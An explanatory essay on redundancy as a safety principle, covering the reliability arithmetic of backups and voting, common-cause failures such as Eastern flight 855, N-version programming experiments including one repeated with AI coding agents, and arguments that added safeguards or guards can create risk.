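# Redundancy as a Safe-Design Principle, from Reliability Engineering to AI

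## How backup components make a system more reliable

Redundancy means having more than one component able to perform a critical function, so that one failure does not stop it. An airliner can keep flying after losing an engine, and a hospital keeps a generator in case the mains supply fails. The principle belongs to reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how often equipment fails and tries to make it fail less, and nuclear regulators later wrote it into their rules. People working on AI safety have since borrowed it, for instance by proposing that several monitors watch one AI system. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much a backup improves reliability if components fail independently, but that assumption is often false.

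A traveller who sets two alarm clocks for an early flight is using redundancy, since either clock is enough. If both clocks plug into the same wall socket, a power cut stops both, so a careful traveller runs one on batteries. Building redundant components differently, so that they are less likely to share a fault, is called diversity. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) defines diversity as a feature of systems that are already redundant, so under this definition a system can be redundant without being diverse, but not the reverse.

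Defense in depth is a wider idea than redundancy, and means using several successive layers of protection, usually of different kinds, against the same harm. A traveler with an early flight might set several alarm clocks, ask a friend to telephone at six, and buy a ticket that is also valid on the next flight. The ticket limits the damage if the clocks and the friend fail to wake the traveler.

Fail-safe design makes a component fail harmlessly, without needing a second component. A fail-safe alarm clock would ring when it lost power, so the traveller would lose some sleep but catch the plane.

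### Chains of parts, and backups

Take first a system with no backups, in which every part has to work. Suppose also that the parts fail independently, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails. The chance that the system works is then the product of the chances for its parts:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 parts to work, and each part has a 0.99 probability of working, independently of the others. The machine then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so it fails nearly two times in three.

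Computer designers faced this product law early. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered space and military computers that nobody could repair while they ran. A typical job might require a 95% chance of running for a hundred hours without failure, but a hundred hours was roughly the average time a computer then ran before failing. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times longer to meet that requirement.

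Engineers often count reliability in nines. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability, so a reliability of 0.9 is one nine, 0.99 is two and 0.999 is three. Each further nine means ten times as many uses between failures. A chain of a hundred parts has about two fewer nines than each of its parts, so each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999 for the chain to reach 0.99.

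If n components can each do the whole job, the system fails only when all of them fail. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is pⁿ. With p = 0.01, two components fail together 1 time in 10,000 and three fail together 1 time in a million, so each added component adds two nines of reliability. A second copy doubles the cost of the component but cuts failures a hundredfold. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), a Bell Labs paper, argues for redundancy because getting the same gain from better parts may be far more expensive.

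How much backup parts improve reliability depends on where they are placed. Suppose we add a hundred parts to the hundred-part chain described earlier. If they form a complete second chain, the probability that at least one chain works is 1 − 0.634², or about 0.60. If each original part gets its own backup instead, each pair works with probability 0.9999, and all hundred pairs work with probability of about 0.99. The second chain helps less because one failed part disables its whole chain, even if the other ninety-nine parts work.

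### Running and standby backups

A backup can run all the time, like the second engine, or stand by until something fails, like the hospital's generator. A backup on standby wears less. If units fail at a constant rate while running and never while idle, two units running together last on average 1.5 times as long as a single unit, while one unit with an idle spare lasts twice as long as a single unit.

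The saving comes at a price, because something has to notice the failure and switch over, and the switch can fail too. The system is lost if the first unit fails and then either the switch fails, or the switch works and the spare fails:

p × [s + (1 − s) × p]

Here s is the switch's failure probability. If the unit, the spare and the switch each fail 1% of the time, the result is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 2 in 10,000, twice the figure for an ideal switch. Adding more spares doesn't help much. With an ideal switch, a third unit would reduce the failure probability to 1 in a million, but with this switch it is still about 1 in 10,000, because the first unit and the switch fail together that often.

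### Voting

Switching to a backup requires knowing that a component has failed. A dead generator is easy to spot, but a faulty computer may keep producing answers, and when two computers disagree, nobody can tell from the answers alone which one is wrong. Adding a third computer makes voting possible, which means combining redundant outputs by a rule, such as accepting whatever two of the three agree on.

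The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and trusting the majority. His lectures appeared in print in 1956. For three machines, each correct with probability r, the majority is correct if all three are (probability r³) or if exactly two are (probability 3r²(1 − r)). Added together:

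R = 3r² − 2r³

If three machines fail independently and each is right with probability r, their majority vote is right with probability 3r² − 2r³. With r = 0.9 this gives 0.972, so failures drop from 10 in 100 to fewer than 3. At r = 0.5 the vote is only as reliable as one machine. Below 0.5 the majority is wrong more often than any one machine, and with r = 0.4 the vote is right with probability 0.352.

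The system also needs a voter to count the votes. If there is only one, the system cannot work without it, so its reliability v multiplies the whole expression. At r = 0.9, a voter less reliable than 0.9/0.972, about 0.926, makes the system less reliable than a single component. Von Neumann saw that this problem is general, because every output comes from some last component and a machine built this way cannot be more reliable than that component. He calculated that if each vote-counting element errs with probability 1/6 or more, repeated voting eventually makes the output random. If each errs 8% of the time, the error rate of the whole system settles near 10%.

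Von Neumann's construction was also far too large to build. It roughly tripled the number of parts for each step of a calculation, so 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. His second method, which he called multiplexing, replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires and read the state of the bundle as a whole, so the last component no longer limited the machine's reliability. But to run eight hours between errors, a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 copies of every line, and von Neumann called such techniques impractical with the technology of the time.

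Lyons and Vanderkulk reduced the extra hardware needed for redundancy to an amount that might be practical. They considered a computer that had to run for as long as its average life, so its reliability was about 0.37. Because that is below one half, using three whole computers and a majority vote would lower reliability to about 0.31. They instead divided the computer into modules, each far more reliable than the whole, and tripled every module. They also tripled the voters so that one failed voter would not stop the machine. With voters of reliability 0.999, 67 modules gave a reliability of 0.95 in a computer 3.2 times the original size. A thousand modules gave the highest attainable reliability, 0.988, at six times the size. Dividing the computer further lowers reliability because it adds so many voters that their failures dominate.

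Lyons and Vanderkulk also found a case in which extra copies do harm. Suppose a timing generator sends pulses to many modules, and designers triple it but, to use fewer voters, wire each copy directly to one of the three sets of modules. When one generator fails, its whole set stops working, and the machine needs every module in both remaining sets. If the generator is equally reliable in both designs, a single generator driving all three sets is the better choice for runs longer than about a fifth of the average life of one set. They presented redundancy as a supplement to good components and simple design, and warned that it could make an already unreliable system worse.

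### Missed alarms and false alarms

Many safety devices can fail in two opposite ways. A relay, an electrically operated switch, can stay open when it should close or stay closed when it should open. Two relays in parallel protect against the first fault, because either can complete the circuit, but they make the second more likely, because either can keep the circuit closed by mistake. Two relays in series protect against the second fault but make the first more likely. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how to build a reliable circuit from unreliable relays by using enough of them and arranging them properly.

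Designers face the same choice with alarms. Suppose each alarm independently misses 1% of real dangers and sounds in 1% of checks made when there is no danger.

| Rule for acting | Misses per 10,000 real dangers | False alarms per 10,000 safe checks |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | 1 | 199 |
| Both of two | 199 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

Acting on either of two alarms cuts misses a hundredfold and nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both does the reverse. The third alarm buys a large improvement on both counts, though for misses alone it is still three times worse than the either-of-two rule. (The 3 is the voting formula again: with r = 0.99, the majority is wrong 0.0298% of the time.)

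The best rule depends on how rare the danger is and how much harm a false alarm does. If a real danger turns up about once in 10,000 checks, the either-of-two rule produces some 200 false alarms for each real one. That may be tolerable for a smoke detector, but much less so for a device that shuts down a power station. According to the IAEA guide, redundancy generally raises reliability but also the probability of spurious operation, and designers commonly use voting to balance the two. Fail-safe design involves the same trade, because a detector that sounds when it breaks produces a false alarm instead of a possible miss.

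### The single-failure criterion

Nuclear regulation made redundancy a requirement that designers can meet without calculating probabilities. Under the single-failure criterion in the US Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, adopted in 1971, designers assume that a component has failed and show that the safety system still works. A single failure is any occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure, so if one short circuit would disable two pumps, the design must survive the loss of both.

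Under the IAEA's version, the system should pass the test even while part of it is out of service for permitted maintenance and any faults that routine tests cannot detect are already present. Two pumps may therefore be too few even where one is enough for the job, because one could fail while the other is being serviced.

The single-failure criterion also leaves out some kinds of failure. The Atomic Energy Commission put off detailed requirements for "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". The IAEA excludes errors in design, manufacture and maintenance from the single-failure analysis, reasoning that nobody can predict the effects of an unknown error. It covers them in a separate analysis of common-cause failure, where one cause makes several components fail. A plant could therefore satisfy the single-failure criterion even if all its backups had the same design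 mistake.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has begun to rely less on the single-failure criterion. Its optional licensing route, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants who choose it estimate the risks of their design by probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic method, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a departure from standard design rules such as single-failure assumptions. Relying more on estimated probabilities makes it more important to multiply them correctly. A further proposal in July 2026 would let applicants under the older rules justify deviations from the General Design Criteria without a separate exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

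That multiplication is valid only if the components fail independently. The probability that both components fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. Writing p² assumes that the first failure doesn't change the probability of the second. The figures for spares, votes and alarms all depend on this. Lyons and Vanderkulk listed independence among their assumptions. Von Neumann adopted independence for simplicity, but called it "a good deal more realistic" to suppose that malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the whole network. The IAEA tells analysts not to multiply failure probabilities as if components were fully independent unless the components are diverse, physically separated and electrically isolated, and also meet its conditions on communications and on withstanding hazards such as earthquakes.

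## Why backups fail together

On May 5, 1983, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 855 assumed that their plane's engines would fail independently. The flight had left Miami for Nassau with 162 passengers on a Lockheed L-1011, which had three engines and could fly safely on two. About twenty minutes after takeoff, the low oil pressure light for engine 2 came on, so the captain shut that engine down and turned back. Eight minutes later, the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew told air traffic control that they suspected the gauges, because the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "almost nil". The captain later put the chance at "one in millions".

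The gauges were right. Engine 3 stopped, then engine 1, and the aircraft glided down from about 13,000 feet while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. At about 4,000 feet, the flight crew restarted engine 2 on their third attempt. They landed at Miami on that engine alone, and nobody was hurt.

In its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced all three failures to the previous night's maintenance. Two mechanics had replaced each engine's magnetic probe, which collects metal particles from the oil. Each probe needs O-rings to stop oil leaking past it. The mechanics had always taken probes from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the O-rings already on. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three probes from the stockroom. These had none, but they were tagged as serviceable, and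 neither mechanic checked for O-rings. They ran each engine's starter for about ten seconds and saw no leak. Eastern's later tests showed that a leak takes about twenty seconds to appear.

Eastern had changed more than 100,000 of these probes since late 1981 and had recorded twelve incidents with them, so a change went wrong roughly 1 time in 10,000. If mistakes on different engines were independent, all three changes would go wrong together about once in a trillion times. But these mistakes weren't independent, because both mechanics had made the same assumption about parts from the same shelf, so using a different mechanic for engine 2 didn't help. None of the twelve earlier incidents had stopped more than one engine, and Eastern's managers had blamed each on the individual mechanic.

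This was a common-cause failure. If the components also fail in the same way, as these engines did, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Backups can share more than maintenance. The crew of flight 855 first suspected a shared power supply, and one circuit did feed all three oil quantity gauges, though it was working. One fire or flood can disable backups in the same location. Backups can also share a design. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Even components with different designs may share a faulty specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. Every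 fault that testers found when they compared the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification.

### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for shared causes with a single number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. Suppose each of two components fails with probability p and has beta factor β. A shared cause then disables both with probability βp, and each fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. The chance of losing both is about

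βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that all components fail is 0.001 + 0.000081 for two components, or about 1 in 925. If their failures were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000. A third identical component only lowers the probability to about 1 in 999, and adding more can't lower it below βp, which is 1 in 1,000. So the first backup adds about one nine of reliability instead of two, and later ones add almost nothing. Reducing β to 0.02 would help much more than adding a third component, since two components would then fail together about 1 time in 3,400.

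The formula treats every shared cause as disabling all the components at once, which is too pessimistic for large groups. Nuclear plant analysts therefore use a related measure, the alpha factor, which separates events that disable two components from those that disable three or more. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimated alpha factors from plant records for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. In pairs of components, about 2% of failure events disabled both, down from an estimated 4% in older records. In groups of three, about 0.5% of events disabled all three.

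These figures imply a beta factor of about 0.04. Out of 100 failure events in a pair, 98 disable one component and 2 disable both, so 4 of the 102 component failures are shared. If each component fails 1% of the time, both fail together about 1 time in 2,000, five times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Components vary widely around the industry average. In pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1% of failures to start disabled both pumps. For the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, the figure was 15% for clogging in extreme environmental conditions, presumably because neighbouring screens face the same debris. Some estimates are also based on very little evidence. For one kind of turbine-driven pump, Ma and Kvarfordt had data on no shared failures and at most one independent failure, so their estimate is close to the industry average they started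 with.

Shared failures in US plants have become much rarer. Ma and Kvarfordt counted about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001, including partial failures, and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events in which every component in a group failed completely fell from five a year to one every two years.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Redundancy is harder to achieve in software, because every copy of a program contains the same faults. N-version programming tries to solve this by running several programs written separately to the same specification and taking the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its leading proponent, conjectured that programmers working independently would be unlikely to make the same errors. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

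Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. They recorded a failure if any of 241 outputs differed.

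Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with more than one failure would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*

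Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail in 37 of the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities didn't prevent programmers from making the same mistakes.

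Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and said it did not show that N-version programming was useless. But they recommended delaying its use in crucial systems until more evidence was available.

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers". They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare. In 1990 Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. The critics' 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms, which left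 programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with twenty programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had led a group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, to the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson's.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the majority make similar errors, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a flight-control computer, but the distinction between a wrong answer and no answer matters where stopping is safe. Swedish railways, for example, ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the outputs differed.

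Later evidence partly supports the critics' view that a better development process helps. In the NASA experiment, according to Bishop, the average group of three voting programs failed only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter development rules and more testing, the average group did about 13 times better than a single program, largely because the programs shared fewer faults. Better development can therefore make joint failures rarer, but that doesn't show that the remaining failures are independent.

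### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had given a general reason in 1985, before the dispute began. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never communicate will still tend to fail on the hard ones. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. A single program's failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ]. Two programs written separately fail together on that input with probability θ², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ²:

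E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random half of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 25 inputs per million. But a million inputs include 10,000 hard ones, and both programs fail on a quarter of those, or 2,500, which is 100 times as many. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2.

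The structure of a task can also make failures coincide. Suppose an output is true when any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error stays hidden unless all the other conditions are false. The same inputs therefore expose errors in different programs, even if the errors are unrelated. Bishop points out that the anti-missile task contains many such steps and could be close to a worst case.

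Joint failures can also be rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that when two programs come from different development processes, the inputs that are hard for one may not be hard for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Bishop gives an example from the reactor programs, where one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and another only a wrong 0, so the two programs were never wrong together.

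### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

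| Per million inputs | Knight and Leveson (27 programs) | Ron and colleagues (48 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a voting triple | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

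The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but voting helped them less. Three student programs voting together failed about 17 times less often than a single student program, while three AI-written programs failed only 3 times less often than a single AI-written one. The number of joint failures doesn't show this difference, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which fifteen fail.

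The most widespread fault in the AI-written programs was a geometric mistake. Some launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Changing the tool or the programming language often made no difference. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different coding tools.

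Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They tried every possible triple of programs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 never failed. However, 10,296 of the triples contained at least two flawless programs, so they couldn't fail a majority vote. Of the other 7,000, only 1,548 never failed. The remaining 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program.

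Much of the fall in mean failures from 387 to 131 is also due to one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting therefore protected well against an unusually bad program but poorly against the shared mistake. The experiment covers a single task with one program per configuration, and the models' training data may have included discussions of the 1986 specification.

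### What separation and diversity can do

Physical separation works well against physical causes of failure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, think it reasonable to assume that hardware components fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from their surroundings. They don't extend this assumption to design faults, because a second computer in another room still has the same design.

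Operators can maintain redundant parts at different times. If Eastern had serviced the three engines on different nights, flight 855 would probably have lost only one engine to the missing O-rings. Eastern instead began issuing the O-rings in a separate packet with each probe, and required mechanics to run the starter for at least thirty seconds. The NTSB recorded no further engine shutdowns from this cause. When Ma and Kvarfordt sorted shared failures in nuclear plants by the best defense against them, changes to maintenance came first and diversity fourth.

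Diversity is the main defense against shared design faults, but the components have to differ in ways that affect which faults they have. Bishop suggests that it may be better to use systems that protect against the same danger by different means, which also gives some protection against a mistaken specification. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so they don't need to vote. Where only one approach is available, Bishop considers diverse programs most trustworthy when each is already unlikely to contain a fault, because two flawless programs can then outvote a faulty one.

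Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued that at the failure rates aviation requires, it is impossible to measure how independent a set of diverse programs is before relying on them. For critical systems, the required rate can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million hours. In a hundred years of continuous testing, each program would fail about nine times, and there would be a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. Having seen none, the testers would naturally conclude that the programs were independent and estimate that a voting triple fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours. The real rate would be more than 300 times higher. No practical amount of testing can confirm independence for programs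 that almost never fail, although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute it for programs that fail fairly often.

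## How added safeguards can create risk

Shared causes limit how much a backup can help. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that an added safeguard can even make an accident more likely. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a small local problem and the operators' misunderstanding of it led to a serious crisis.

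### Complexity and coupling

Parts of any large plant fail fairly often, usually without much harm. Perrow argued that two properties of a system determine whether a small failure can grow into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. For example, if a leaking pipe wets the wiring of an unrelated gauge, operators see a strange reading and may respond to a problem that doesn't exist. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance in one spreads before anyone can intervene. A factory with spare stock between its machines is loosely coupled, because one machine can stop for an hour while the others keep running.

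If a system is complex but loosely coupled, operators often have time to work out what is happening. If it is tightly coupled but simple, designers can often predict the failures and prepare automatic responses. Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled would inevitably have some accidents. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

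Designers usually add warnings and backups to prevent accidents, but each is another part that can break, mislead the operators or interfere with something else. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Adding ten safety devices increases the number of parts by 10% but the number of pairs by 21%, to 5,995. Most pairs never interact, but the designers have to find the ones that do. Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes Perrow's conclusion that attempts to make such systems safer only make accidents more likely, so nobody should build the ones whose accidents would be extremely serious.

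One example is the partial meltdown of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in October 1966. The reactor was cooled by liquid sodium, which flowed up through the fuel from below the core. Late in the design, someone worried that if the core melted, metal panels below it would funnel the molten fuel into one place, where the chain reaction could restart. The designers added six cone-shaped guides to spread the fuel out and covered the guides with thin zirconium liners to protect them from the heat. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that two liners came loose and the sodium carried them up against the bottom of the core. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the zirconium blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted.

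The accident shows how a part added to limit a meltdown can cause one, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. The reactor's instruments had shown unusually high temperatures in June and again in August, so the workers had months to find the fault. Like the crew of flight 855, they suspected the instruments. They moved four fuel assemblies to test this and restarted the reactor. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. Workers later decided that the guides served no useful safety function and removed them, and the reactor restarted.

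Perrow's general theory is also hard to test. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft have very few accidents. Mining, which ranks lower on both properties, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote that the ratings may partly reflect how often each kind of system has accidents, which would make the argument circular. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses from the handling of nuclear weapons, but these don't settle the question because, as Leveson and colleagues note, they could be evidence of good luck or of good defenses.

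### Why more guards may give less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

One risk is that "adding extra components can inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error". Sagan used the example of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and on each flight every engine independently has a 1% chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic fire. Crashes per million flights then fall from about 10,010 with one engine to 120 with two and 31 with three, but rise to 40 with four, because the fourth engine adds more fire risk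 than it removes risk of all the engines stopping.

Each added guard might secretly work for the attackers, just as each added engine might catch fire. If 1 recruit in 100 is such an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance.

Sagan's second reason is shirking: people take less care when they know that others are responsible for the same job. Psychologists have documented this as the bystander effect. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this effect contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down despite reviews involving more than 100 people. The number of reviewers doesn't show that they shirked, since they may all have lacked the information needed to notice the mistake.

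The third is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because protection seems ample. Managers who feel well protected may open more nuclear facilities or run the existing ones harder. A well-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, with a second ring behind the first as a backup. According to Leveson and colleagues, the backup helped persuade decision makers that they could launch in cold weather, since the second ring would hold if the primary one failed. But the primary ring's failure led the second to fail too. Decision makers might have waited for warmer weather if there had been only one ring.

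Conscientious workers get around safeguards that slow them down, a problem Norman adds to Sagan's list. They prop locked doors open with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember.

### How many guards are too many?

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004) examines in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A single guard is 75% effective. Each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of every guard, so with n guards each has effectiveness

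e = 0.75 − 0.15 × (n − 1)

If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force stops it with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With two guards, each is 60% effective, so the force is 1 − 0.4² = 84% effective, which is the maximum. A third guard lowers this slightly, and with six, each guard is completely ineffective.

Bunn replaced the subtraction with a multiplication, so each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Bunn also tried a 5% loss, and a model in which guards at first make each other more effective. In that model, a lone guard is 10% effective, and each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, after which effectiveness slowly declines.

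| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then falls slowly, to 85% with ten and 70% with fifteen. The collapse at six guards in Sagan's calculation therefore comes from subtracting rather than multiplying. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces, so people experienced in securing them evidently don't expect a collapse. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's point was that the people who hire guards overlook these effects. Bunn also says that no public data show how strong the effects are and nobody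 can settle the shape of the curve from first principles.

Bunn gives reasons to expect errors in both directions. Hiring in a hurry can mean less training and weaker background checks, and existing guards may have to work longer hours. Interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American plants after 2001. But guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might make them willing to fight.

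A larger force can also guard against insiders more easily because it has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone in a position to cause a catastrophe. Organizations that handle nuclear weapons routinely use this rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. Suppose again that 1 recruit in 100 is an insider. If one insider can defeat a force of five, the risk is about 5%. If it takes at least two insiders to defeat a force of twenty that uses the two-person rule, the risk is at most 1.7%, provided the insiders were recruited independently. The larger force is then safer, even though it is more likely to contain an insider.

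Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two. In the simulation, which Ghaffarzadegan's earlier conference version describes in detail, facilities need ten guards but start with eight, and managers keep hiring as long as security seems too low. When the force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it, the chance that a guard is an infiltrator rises steeply. Security improves at first but then falls, so the managers hire still more guards.

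In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking meant that more guards were needed for the same security, but it did not by itself cause a lasting fall in security. The simulation assumed that guards are 70% effective when the force is 20% too large, and 55% effective when it is at least twice the necessary size. If ten guards are needed, twelve have the strength of only 8.4 fully effective guards, but twenty have the strength of 11, so managers who keep hiring eventually get the security they want. In Sagan's subtractive model, more hiring would not achieve this, because the model assumes that effectiveness keeps falling as guards are added, whereas Ghaffarzadegan's assumes that it levels off.

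Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself either, but it led managers to add facilities until the guards were barely adequate, which left the system vulnerable to infiltration. Security recovered when managers expanded both the guard force and their capacity to supervise it. That result depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that better supervision keeps infiltrators out.

### Double-checking on hospital wards

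Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to show how well guards back each other up, but hospitals use human redundancy every day. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied whether this helps. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the dose had been checked.

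Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses fully double-checked 93.5% of these, but the checks were independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. In nearly all the other double-checks, one nurse gave the second nurse information that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be. Westbrook and colleagues call this a primed check. The second nurse can easily repeat the first one's mistake, so the two checks share a cause of failure.

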